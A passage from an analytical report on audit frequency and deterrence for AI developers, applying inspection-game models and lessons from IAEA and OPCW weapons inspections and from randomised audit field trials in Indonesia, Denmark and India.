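The condition is the same for a developer that plans to stop sooner, because a shorter violation reduces the expected gain and the expected loss in the same proportion. If the filter saves $400 million a year and detection costs $1 billion, audits with d = 0.5 deter the violation if they average just over 0.8 a year. Unpredictable audits averaging less than one a year can therefore deter a violation that scheduled quarterly audits cannot. This assumes that detection costs the developer the same amount however long the violation has lasted. It also assumes that audits err independently, but a test that misses a problem in March may well miss it again in June.

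In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) model a firm that profits from its reputation for quality and a regulator whose inspections publicly reveal the firm's current quality. If the regulator mainly wants to motivate the firm to make an effort, the cheapest policy is to inspect at random, with a constant probability per unit of time. If it mainly wants information, regular reviews are better, because a random inspection may come so soon after the last one that there is little to learn.

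When both aims matter, the best policy follows each inspection with a "holiday", during which the regulator doesn't inspect the firm. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms at once and puts the rest into a pool for random inspection. The holiday is tolerable because quality changes slowly, so a firm that slacks off during it may still have poor quality when inspections resume. But a developer can change a filter setting in minutes, so it could commit that kind of violation during a holiday and reverse it before inspections resume.

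### How soon an audit finds a lasting violation

Some violations leave evidence, such as training on forbidden data or a false statement in a safety report. For these, fixed inspection dates are much less of a problem, and the main issue is delay in detection. Avenhaus and Krieger quote the stated aim of nuclear safeguards, which is to deter "by the risk of early detection", and devote much of their work to games in which the two sides compete over the time between a violation and its discovery.

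With four random audits a year and d = 0.5, the average delay is six months. If audits instead take place exactly every three months, the average delay is also six months for a developer that violates just after an audit, but four and a half months for one that violates at a time unrelated to the schedule. For lasting violations, regular dates therefore do at least as well as random ones, and they are easier to staff.

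Avenhaus models a year that ends with a thorough inspection, which is certain to find any violation. Weaker interim inspections can only find it sooner. The developer gains more the longer a violation goes undetected, and incurs a fixed penalty when the inspector finds it. If the penalty exceeds a full year's gain, the developer complies without any interim inspections, which would only add false alarms.

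If a developer gains $400 million a year from a violation, a final inspection alone deters it when the penalty is above $400 million. Adding a mid-year inspection that catches every violation halves the required penalty to $200 million, because no violation can then last more than six months. If the interim inspection catches only half of violations, it is best held four months into the year, and the required penalty is about $267 million. False alarms raise these figures.

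This model's weakest assumption for AI is that the final inspection is certain to detect a violation. That requires records that survive until the end of the year and an auditor with access to them. Requiring developers to keep logs and old model versions may therefore deter violations more than extra visits would, because even brief violations would remain detectable.

### Sampling from many items

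An auditor with access to the records still has to choose which ones to inspect. A developer may have hundreds of checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), deployments for different customers, and far more logs than anyone could read.

Suppose r of N items are bad and the auditor checks n at random. Each bad item escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N, so all r escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ʳ. Setting this equal to an acceptable miss probability β and solving for n gives

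**n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/r))**.

If five of 100 checkpoints are bad, an inspector needs to check 37 to have a 90% chance of finding at least one bad checkpoint, and 13 to have a 50% chance. If only one is bad, a 90% chance requires checking 90. When the share of bad items is fixed, the total number of items hardly affects how many checks are needed. With 500 bad items among 10,000, also 5%, about 46 checks give a 90% chance.

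Deterring a violation takes far fewer checks than finding it reliably. With the stakes in the running example, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter the developer, and three checks achieve that if five of 100 checkpoints are bad. If the developer can get the same gain from a single bad checkpoint, the auditor needs 11 checks. The auditor should therefore plan for the smallest number of bad items that would make a violation worthwhile.

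These figures assume that checking a bad item always reveals the problem. If a check reveals the problem with probability d, the auditor must divide the sample size by d, so 37 checks become 74 when d is 0.5. When d is 0.3, checking all 100 items still leaves a 17% chance of missing all five bad ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 data-protection controls each year, with a detection probability d of 0.8. The chance of catching a given deficient control is 32% in a single audit and 69% over three years. The book concludes that improving detection and targeting helps more than adding auditors, because automated checks can raise d at almost no extra cost.

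The three-year figure assumes a fresh random draw every year. An auditor that tested every control before repeating any would cover all 20 in three years, and its chance of catching a lasting deficiency would rise to at least 80%. But after the first audit, the company would know that the eight controls just tested wouldn't be tested the following year. Rotation is therefore better than fresh draws only for deficiencies that the company can't quickly fix or move.

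Dresher warned in his memorandum that the inspected party might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws its sample. If a developer supplies the list of checkpoints and leaves off the bad ones, no sample size will help. The developer can also pad the list with harmless checkpoints. Adding 100 to the original 100 doubles the checks needed for a 90% chance of finding a bad one, from 37 to 74. The auditor needs an independent way to establish which checkpoints exist, such as comparing the list with records of computing use.

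### Developers and violators that adapt

Auditors can do better than random sampling if they know where problems are likely. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, cite New York City's inspections for illegally divided housing. The share of inspections that found conditions bad enough for an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70% after the city began using data to choose buildings.

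In their model, such targeting can fail. Risk switches between high and low, and the inspector can learn of a switch only by inspecting. If it stops checking whenever the data suggest low risk, it cannot notice when the risk returns. In the long run, an inspector that uses data in this short-sighted way does no better than one that ignores the data. The best policy is to keep checking at a reduced level when risk appears low, partly to keep learning.

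An inspector that wants to keep learning is also less tempted to skip audits of developers that seem to comply. Che and colleagues find that this lowers the rate of violations even without a binding plan. The benefit disappears if the inspected parties see the same data as the inspector, because they can then work out when the inspector will inspect less. An AI developer usually knows what auditors have found in its own models, so AI auditing may be close to this case. The model also assumes a large population of violators who each act rarely and don't consider how they affect future inspections, whereas a large developer would consider this.

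A developer may also change the violation itself. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models a firm that can respond to a penalty by redesigning its harmful conduct, so that the regulator has to detect it again. When penalties are limited, the firm either complies from the start, stops only once the regulator recognises the violation, or keeps redesigning indefinitely.

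A simplified calculation shows how the three arise. In this example, a violation earns $10 million a month, the penalty is $30 million each time the regulator recognises the violation, and a redesign costs $20 million.

| Average time to recognition | What pays for the firm |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | Complying, since the first violation earns less than the penalty |
| 3 to 5 months | Violating once, then stopping |
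| Over 5 months | Redesigning after every penalty |

If the regulator cuts the time it takes to recognise a violation from 12 months to six, it handles twice as many cases a year and collects twice as much in penalties, but the firm does as much harm as before. The firm gives up only when recognition takes less than five months. Jin and colleagues find the same kind of threshold for investment in AI monitoring. Below it, more monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing total harm. If the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper, the threshold rises. In the example, halving the cost of a redesign means the regulator must recognise violations within four months.

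False alarms matter here too, because people have to review what the AI flags. Jin and colleagues find that when reviewers are scarce, the precision of the flags is as important as how many violations the system detects. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article, makes a similar argument. It distinguishes detecting conduct from recognising a new pattern as harmful, and argues that enforcement depends on how fast agencies learn such patterns. An AI auditor that reruns last year's tests may detect conduct quickly but be very bad at recognising new harmful patterns. Neither work measures where the threshold lies for any real regulator.

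Companies can also adapt by submitting misleading reports. In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulate a company that reports a figure between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. They have in mind the EU's rules for large online platforms, under which 12 half-yearly reports would cover six years. The auditor checks some rounds and flags a report if it differs from the truth by more than sampling error would explain. In the main tests, the company overstates its figure by 0.05.

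| When the company overstates | Audits | Average rounds before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | Every third round, dates public | 2 |
| Only in rounds without an audit | Every third round, dates public | Never |
| Every round | Four random rounds, dates secret | 1.3 |
| Only in rounds it guesses are safe | Four random rounds, dates secret | 2.1 |
| Every round, with a smaller sample | Every third round, dates public | Never |
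| Every round, with a smaller sample | The same, with a minimum sample size | 2 |

Choosing the dates at random made no difference when the auditor published them. The company reported honestly in the four audited rounds and overstated in the other eight. When the auditor kept the dates secret and published only how it drew them, it caught the company in all 30 simulations, whether the company ignored the schedule or tried to guess it.

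A company that bases its figure on 100 cases instead of 1,000 widens the margin for sampling error from about 0.03 to almost 0.10. An overstatement of 0.05 fits inside that margin, so even auditing every round would not catch it. A minimum sample size of 500 exposes the tactic at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had few cases to report. Burnat and Davidson also tested auditing every round after a suspicious gap. Against the smaller sample, this policy led to more audits but still no detection, and a company that knew the regular audit dates never triggered the policy.

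The benchmark has no gains or penalties, so it can't show whether any of these tactics would be worthwhile. It also makes the optimistic assumption that the auditor learns the true figure at every inspection. The results are best read as a list of gaps to close in an audit plan before calculating how often to carry it out.

### What counts as a period when models change weekly

In Dresher's game a period can be a date or an event, and for AI the natural event is a new version of a model. The choice can greatly change how many audits are needed. The deep audit in the running example (d = 0.8) had to cover one release in eight, which means one audit every two years for a developer with four releases a year, but six or seven a year for one that updates its model every week.

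The higher number is right only if each weekly version offers a separate gain of $100 million. If $100 million is the gain for a whole year, each week is worth about $2 million, and if the loss stays at $1 billion, one audit every eight years would be enough on average. But a regulator may well impose a smaller penalty for a violation that lasted a week. If the penalty shrinks in proportion to the gain, the requirement returns to one version in eight, or six to seven audits a year. When violations are short, the proportional penalties that let von Stengel's inspector ignore unseen history therefore require many more audits than a fixed penalty would.

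Dividing the year more finely is not a problem in itself. *On the asymptotic behavior of a discrete time inspection game* (Krieger, 2008) shows that, for a single interim inspection, a game with a finite number of possible inspection dates is closely related to one in which the inspection can come at any moment. An auditor can therefore set an annual inspection rate without considering version numbers, provided it has good estimates of how fast the gain accumulates and how large the penalty would be.

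The length of an audit is a harder problem. The EU Code's minimum of 20 business days for most evaluations would span four weekly versions, so the auditors' report would describe a model that the developer had already replaced. If the developer has to archive every version, the auditor can sample from the year's 52 versions. If five of them have the problem, the auditor needs 19 checks for a 90% chance of examining at least one of the five. At four weeks per check, that is about a year and a half of work for a single team. Two checks give a chance of about 18%, which would still deter the developer at the stakes in the running example if the checks always found the problem when it was there.

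Auditors could also base the timing of inspections on the size of each change, with a light automated check on every version and a deep audit after a major one. Von Stengel mentions a related extension, in which a random number of "suspicious events" replaces the fixed number of periods. A size-based rule would give the developer a reason to split a major change into several small ones, so auditors would have to measure the total change since the last deep audit.

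## The record of nuclear and chemical weapons inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent decades working out how often, how thoroughly and with how much warning to inspect nuclear sites. According to the IAEA, in 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states, an average of between two and three per location. In 2022 the IAEA said it regularly sent out about 275 inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Inspectors from both bodies enter sites that contain secrets, under rules that the inspected governments helped to negotiate.

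### How the IAEA sets its effort

The IAEA starts from an amount of material and a deadline. The amount is the "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The deadline, called the timeliness goal, is how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. It depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would take to turn the material into metal weapon parts if it had already built and tested everything else. The significant quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) lists the standard timeliness goals for uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20% of it.

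| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in most other forms | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% enrichment | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

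For the most dangerous material, the goal for detecting a diversion is longer than the time needed to turn the material into weapon parts. A state that diverted highly enriched metal could have those parts in ten days, while an inspectorate that met its goal might take a month to notice. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a critical set of lecture slides, argues that timely detection is impossible in any country with a plant for making nuclear fuel, declared or hidden. The slides also cite an internal IAEA audit from 2005, which counted 12 surveillance camera blackouts of more than 30 hours in six years. The agency learned of them only when inspectors collected the recordings, every 90 days.

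Inspectors usually check a random sample of items. The agency's standard detection probabilities are 0.2 (low), 0.5 (medium) and 0.9 (high), and it generally sets the false alarm rate at about 1%. It calculates the sample size with the formula in the previous section, taking the number of bad items to be the fewest that a state would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity.

Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each with 2 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. A state would have to empty 13 of them to get 25 kg. Inspectors need to check four containers to reach the low level of detection probability, 11 for the medium level and 33 for the high level. The state could instead take a little from every container, which a quick check that uranium is present would miss. Inspectors therefore divide the sample between quick checks and slower, more precise measurements. According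 to the glossary, the real detection probability can fall below the nominal level, because a measurement may fail to identify a bad item in the sample.

The IAEA does not derive these levels from what a state would gain or lose by cheating. It expects better detection to deter more, but calls the amount of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable". Under the deterrence condition, if an inspection is certain and a false accusation harms a state as much as a true one, the low level deters only a state that would lose, if caught, more than about 5.3 times what it gains by cheating. At the high level, a loss 1.12 times the gain is enough.

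Until the 2000s the agency mostly applied the same criteria to every facility of a given type. It now plans its effort state by state, identifying the plausible routes to one significant quantity of nuclear material and concentrating on the most important. It considers the state's technical abilities, the state's cooperation and its own past experience there, but not any judgement about the state's intentions. Where the agency has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use, it can inspect some facilities less. Che and colleagues' model of data-driven inspection supports reducing the effort in such cases, provided it never falls to zero.

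Inspected states also negotiated limits on how much the agency may inspect. Each year, the smallest facilities can receive only one routine inspection, and a reactor at most 50 person-days of inspection. The agency also needs a state's agreement before it assigns an inspector there.

### Two designs for plants with commercial secrets

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Operators connect many centrifuges with pipes to form a "cascade". A plant that makes reactor fuel at up to 5% enrichment could make weapons material if someone rearranged those pipes. Inspectors therefore want to see the cascade halls, but operators want to keep them out because the machines are commercially valuable and their design would help anyone planning a secret plant.

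In the Hexapartite Safeguards Project, six countries with centrifuge programmes (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) negotiated a compromise with the IAEA and the European inspectorate Euratom between 1980 and 1983. Under the resulting system of **limited-frequency unannounced access**, inspectors arrive on random dates without warning, and the operator must let them into the cascade hall within two hours. Boyer reports four to 12 visits a year for plants with a capacity below 1,000 tonnes of separative work (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation, wipe surfaces for samples and apply seals, following procedures negotiated to protect the operator's technology.

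Two hours' notice gives an operator enough time to cover a sensitive component but probably not enough to undo a rearranged centrifuge cascade. If evidence of the rearrangement lasts a month and any visit in that time would reveal it, four random visits a year have a 28% chance of detecting it, and 12 have a 63% chance.

A violator might need much less than a month to make enough uranium for a weapon. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, consider a plant with a capacity of 500 tonnes of separative work a year and a month's stock of uranium enriched to 5%. After rearranging the pipes, the operator could make about 1.7 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium in three days. With 12 random inspections a year, the chance of a visit during those three days is only 9%, although inspectors might also catch the operator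 rearranging the pipes.

Goldston and colleagues therefore want instruments that monitor the pipes continuously and prompt an unannounced visit when a reading looks wrong. They insist on extremely low false alarm rates. Their large reference plant would have 24 enrichment monitors, and if each ran one test a day with a 1% false alarm rate, inspectors would face about 88 false alarms a year. An operator could also evade the monitors by declaring part of the plant closed for maintenance, since inspectors could not visit every time. For this case, Goldston and colleagues suggest seals on the pipe connections and detectors for the gas that escapes when someone cuts into a pipe.

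The other design, **short-notice random inspection**, began at plants that make reactor fuel. Fuel moves in and out of these plants all year, so an inspector who comes on fixed dates sees only what is there on those dates. The procedure has three steps:

1. The operator files frequent declarations of what has arrived, what the plant has made and what it is about to ship. These go into a "mailbox", a record that the operator should not be able to change later.
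2. The operator keeps the items on site for an agreed time before using or shipping them.
3. Inspectors arrive on a random date at short notice and compare the items with the declarations.

The operator has to submit its declaration before it knows whether anyone will check it. If inspection dates were fixed, the operator could limit its falsifications to entries that no inspector would be able to test. It could also borrow material from another plant before a visit, which the IAEA lists as a concealment method. Random visits make both tactics much riskier.

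Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection for plutonium and for uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice for everything else. Short-notice inspections give less, and the standard agreement lets the agency make some routine visits with no notice. The number of visits varies with the plant. Suppose items stay on site for ten days, and inspectors come six times a year at random and check everything they find. A single false declaration then has a 15% chance of coinciding with a visit. If a diversion requires five false declarations at well-separated times, the chance of catching at least one rises to 56%.

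### Managed access, step by step

Both designs apply to declared plants. For other places, the IAEA relies on the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text dates from 1997. The protocol gives inspectors "complementary access" to a wider range of locations, and Article 7 sets the terms on which a state may protect secrets there.

1. If something does not add up, the agency normally asks the state to explain before it requests access.
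2. The agency gives written notice with its reasons, at least 24 hours ahead. If inspectors are already visiting the site, the notice for another building there can be two hours, or less in exceptional cases.
3. The state may ask for managed access on three grounds: to stop knowledge useful for weapons from spreading, to meet safety or security rules, or to protect commercial secrets. It can identify the places concerned in advance.
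4. The two sides agree on arrangements, which must not prevent the agency from obtaining "credible assurance" that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If a specific question prompted the visit, the agency must still be able to resolve it.
5. At certain locations, a state that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means or at a neighbouring location, without delay.

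Sampling makes it easier to inspect a nuclear facility while protecting its secrets. Inspectors can wipe a cloth across a surface and test it for traces of enriched uranium without learning how the machines work.

The Chemical Weapons Convention goes into more detail about what a state may hide. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The convention's verification annex sets out the sequence:

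1. The requesting state names the site and the suspected breach. The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block the request, which takes three quarters of all its members.
2. The inspected state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry.
3. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site.
4. The state may propose a different boundary for the inspection. If the two sides have not agreed within 72 hours of the team's arrival, the state's boundary applies for the time being, and the two sides continue to negotiate access to the area first requested.
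5. The state must give access inside the boundary first requested within 108 hours of the team's arrival. The inspection can then last up to 84 hours, or longer if both sides agree.

During the inspection, the state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to detecting chemicals on the convention's lists or their breakdown products. It can ask the inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

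In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected breach. For example, it could lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If a developer may redact a report but need not give the auditor another way to answer the question, it has the state's right to shield information without the duty that accompanies it.

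No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. States have reason to be reluctant, because a request amounts to a public accusation, and a team that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in 2017. Even then, other governments relied on fact-finding missions and reviews of Syria's declarations instead of requesting a challenge inspection.

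An unused right to inspect can still deter if governments believe that someone might invoke it. But if they expect that nobody will, the audit frequency q is effectively zero, and neither good inspectors nor heavy penalties can make up for that. The visits to centrifuge halls avoid this problem because they are routine, so nobody has to make an accusation to start one.

### What inspectors caught and what they missed

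Inspectors have been most successful at verifying what states declared. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, a task they completed in 2023. The worst failures have involved undeclared sites and stocks.

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear material about twice a year and found it in place. After the Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq also had an extensive secret weapons programme. Parts of it were close to the research sites that inspectors had been visiting, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress. Routine inspections covered declared material at agreed points, and inspectors did not enter the other buildings.

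Iraq also planned to use the material that inspectors were counting. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from its reactor fuel for a single bomb, but the war interrupted the work. Inspections six months apart would have left enough time to convert the material, which takes one to three months for irradiated fuel and less for fresh fuel.

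The agency was better at detection in North Korea. In 1992 it found that the government was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. The next year the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency could not force it to let inspectors in.

These cases led to the Additional Protocol, which was in force in 144 states by June 2025, according to the IAEA. It lets the agency look for undeclared activities, but ruling them out takes a long time. At the end of 2024, 137 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all of a state's peaceful nuclear material. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it concluded this only for the declared material. A 2026 European Union statement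 again puts the first group at 75 states, with 63 still under evaluation.

Iran concealed nuclear work for years, but its record also includes a clear success for unannounced visits. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Iran acknowledged a second plant, Fordow, in 2009, days before Western leaders revealed it. It had been building that plant inside a mountain. Routine inspections discovered neither plant.

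In 2019 and 2020, IAEA inspectors used complementary access under the Additional Protocol to visit three undeclared locations in Iran, at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, the IAEA's director general told its board in June 2025. The agency had been asking Iran about undeclared material and activities since 2019 (IAEA, 2025). Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which ended such visits.

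The best example of a successful unannounced inspection is the one at Fordow. On 21 January 2023, inspectors found that Iran had connected two cascades, which were enriching uranium to as much as 60%, in a way substantially different from what it had declared. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% considered weapons grade. Iran attributed these to unintended fluctuations, and the agency later said it had no further questions about them. The undeclared change led to a critical report and more frequent visits, a mild penalty. In the deterrence condition, q and d were high enough for inspectors to catch the change, but L was small.

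The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, nearly six years after the agency began asking about the undeclared sites. The next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections and withdrew its staff for their safety. In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement terminated on 20 November.

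Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, about ten significant quantities. According to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency's June report to its board, it cannot say where this material is now or how much remains. Satellite pictures had shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan that had held some of Iran's enriched uranium, but inspectors could not visit the site.

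Damage explains only part of the loss of access. The agency lists 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks left untouched, but it could inspect only the Bushehr nuclear power plant in the period the report covers. Iran argues that the attacks and continuing threats have made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, which halted inspections once more.

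By November little had changed. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, the day before inspectors had planned to visit it. They still do not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reports that Bushehr was again the only site inspected in the last quarter. Four Western governments said the agency had lacked "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched stockpile for a year and a half. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken record that inspectors maintain with seals, cameras and repeated visits. The agency aims to detect any diversion of this material within one month.

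This is the consent problem from the inspection game, where a violator refuses inspection if the consequences of refusing are milder than those of being caught. A state that has already been bombed may also think it has little more to lose by refusing, whether or not it is hiding anything. That makes it hard to infer guilt from a refusal or to deter one with further threats.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

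Nuclear inspectors can detect that a state has removed uranium because less remains than its records show. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so nothing is missing. AI also has no agreed equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, such as an amount of hidden bad behaviour that counts as dangerous. Computing power is the closest equivalent to nuclear material, since chips are scarce and their use can leave records. Those records could help inspectors find an undeclared training run, but inspectors would learn little from them about a withheld test result or a disabled safety filter.

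Despite these differences, a developer could hide a model from auditors by leaving it off the list it gives them, much as Iraq hid its programme. Iran's refusal to give early notice of new facilities raises a similar problem. A rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021 requires states to send the agency design information as soon as they decide to build a facility. An equivalent rule for AI would require developers to report a major training run when they decide on it, well before there is a model to test.

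Speed is a more serious difference. The IAEA bases its inspection deadlines on how long it takes to convert nuclear material for use in a weapon, which ranges from days to months. A developer can change a filter in hours, so by the same logic auditors would have to check it several times a day. Continuous monitoring backed by unannounced visits, which Goldston and colleagues propose for centrifuges, is more realistic than scheduled audits.

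Nuclear inspectors need to detect a diversion early enough for governments to stop a bomb, but AI auditors do not always need to be that fast. If the harm from an AI violation is limited or reversible, late detection can be enough, as with the lasting violations in the previous section. Late detection is much less useful when the harm could be severe and permanent, as it could be if a model helped someone make a biological weapon.

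Late detection also depends on evidence that survives. Uranium particles are hard to clean up, and inspectors in Iran found them at undeclared sites. An AI developer can delete logs and old model versions in minutes, so auditors would need a rule that requires developers to keep both.

The law also favours nuclear inspectors in some ways but not others. States with safeguards agreements have a binding duty to admit them, whereas most outside access to closed AI models has depended on the developer's invitation. But no outside police force can search a sovereign state's enrichment plant. Companies are subject to courts and regulators, and a government with the right laws could search a developer's offices or stop it from selling a model. Refusal could therefore have much more serious consequences for an AI developer than it has had for North Korea or Iran. This advantage disappears if the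 developer is in another country or its own government wants to protect it.

Nuclear practice also suggests a way to settle the dispute over publication. The IAEA's rules from the 1960s, available in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), forbid the agency to publish most of what it learns unless its board and all the states directly concerned agree. Inspectors may still give the board the specific information it needs. This confidentiality weakens deterrence less than redacting the findings for every outside reader, because the people who receive the full findings can act on them. An AI auditor could likewise send a complete report to a regulator and a shorter one to the public, though the regulator would need the power and the will to respond.

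The inspection designs for sites with secrets probably transfer best to AI, but their notice times would not work. Two hours' warning is short enough in a centrifuge hall because undoing the pipework takes longer. A challenge inspection can give a state five days between the first notice and full access, which is tolerable only if traces of banned chemicals remain after a clean-up. A developer could restore a safety filter within either period. Mailbox declarations avoid this problem because the operator commits to them before any notice arrives. A developer could file a record of each model version, its filters and its internal test results before learning which version the auditors had selected. The IAEA checks an operator's declarations with scales and radiation detectors, and AI auditors would also need a technical way to confirm that the model in the record is the one customers are using.

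## Field trials of whether audits change behaviour

Under the deterrence condition, people should cheat less when an audit becomes more likely. Economists have tested this on village officials, taxpayers and factories by changing the audit rules for a random group and comparing that group with the rest. Weapons inspections are a poor test because nobody assigns inspection regimes to states at random. In the economists' trials, the organisers fixed the rules in advance, so the results are relevant to Maschler's announced plan but provide little evidence about the simultaneous game that produces the paradox of penalties.

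### When the audit is certain

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to spend public money, typically about $8,800, on surfacing a dirt road. The national audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In 283 of the villages, selected at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain. The auditors visited one village in each of these subdistricts early to show that the threat was real, and presented their findings at public village meetings.

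To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road, estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and collected local prices and wages. Olken compared the resulting cost estimate with what the village had reported spending. The team also built four short roads to measure how much material is lost when none is stolen.

On average, 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. One of Olken's alternative calculations reduces the difference from 8.5 percentage points to 4.8, which could be due to chance. With culverts and retaining walls included, the difference is about nine points in every version of the calculation.

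The treatment multiplied q by 25 but removed less than a third of the missing spending, probably because d and L stayed low. Auditors reported faults in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly paperwork problems such as missing receipts, and few cases, if any, had enough evidence to prosecute. The main penalty was embarrassment in front of the village, and perhaps defeat at the next election. Olken estimates that missing spending fell to about 6% in audited villages whose head faced re-election within two years. He did not assign elections at random, so this is weaker evidence than the main result, but it fits the theory that the same audit deters more when the penalty for being caught is larger.

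Some officials may have switched to favouritism in hiring, which the auditors did not check when they examined the accounts and the road. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road. The average for all households was 30%. Olken treats this as suggestive, since officials might also have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard.

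Olken also tested whether villagers could do the monitoring, by giving out anonymous comment forms with invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Forms distributed through schools cut missing spending by roughly five to nine percentage points, about as much as the audits did, but those distributed through neighbourhood heads, who worked with the village government, had no measurable effect. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) built on the same experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that villagers' monitoring greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that people make less effort to monitor officials when they can rely on a credible audit.

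### When someone else already holds the records

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent randomly chosen people in both groups letters threatening an audit.

People who had been audited reported substantially more income the following year, which Kleven and colleagues attribute to those people raising their estimate of the chance of detection. The letters also raised reported income, more so when they stated a higher probability of an audit. This is the most direct evidence that people respond to q itself, since the letters changed only what taxpayers expected.

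But the audits also showed that most taxpayers had little opportunity to cheat. According to the working-paper version of *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, the evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party, such as an employer, also reported to the tax authority, and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported about 95% of all income. NBER's summary of the study, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, concludes that these reports explain low evasion in rich countries better than any moral reluctance to cheat. In the inspection game, an independent record raises d to nearly 1 before any auditor visits.

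The results of an AI developer's internal safety tests are like income that only the taxpayer reports, because nobody outside the company has a copy. If the developer rents its chips from a cloud company, its use of computing power is closer to a salary that an employer also reports, because the cloud company keeps its own records. But some cloud companies invest in the developers they serve, so they are less neutral than an ordinary employer.

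### When the audited party chooses the auditor

Tax auditors work for the state, but in most private audit markets the audited company hires and pays the auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an auditor. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. The rules look strict on paper, since the regulator can strike off auditors who file inaccurate reports and no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

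Plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile factory would cost roughly $800. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer from this gap that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and made up the figures.

Their experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the rules changed for two years:

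- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings. Auditors knew the odds of such a recheck, but the visits were unannounced.
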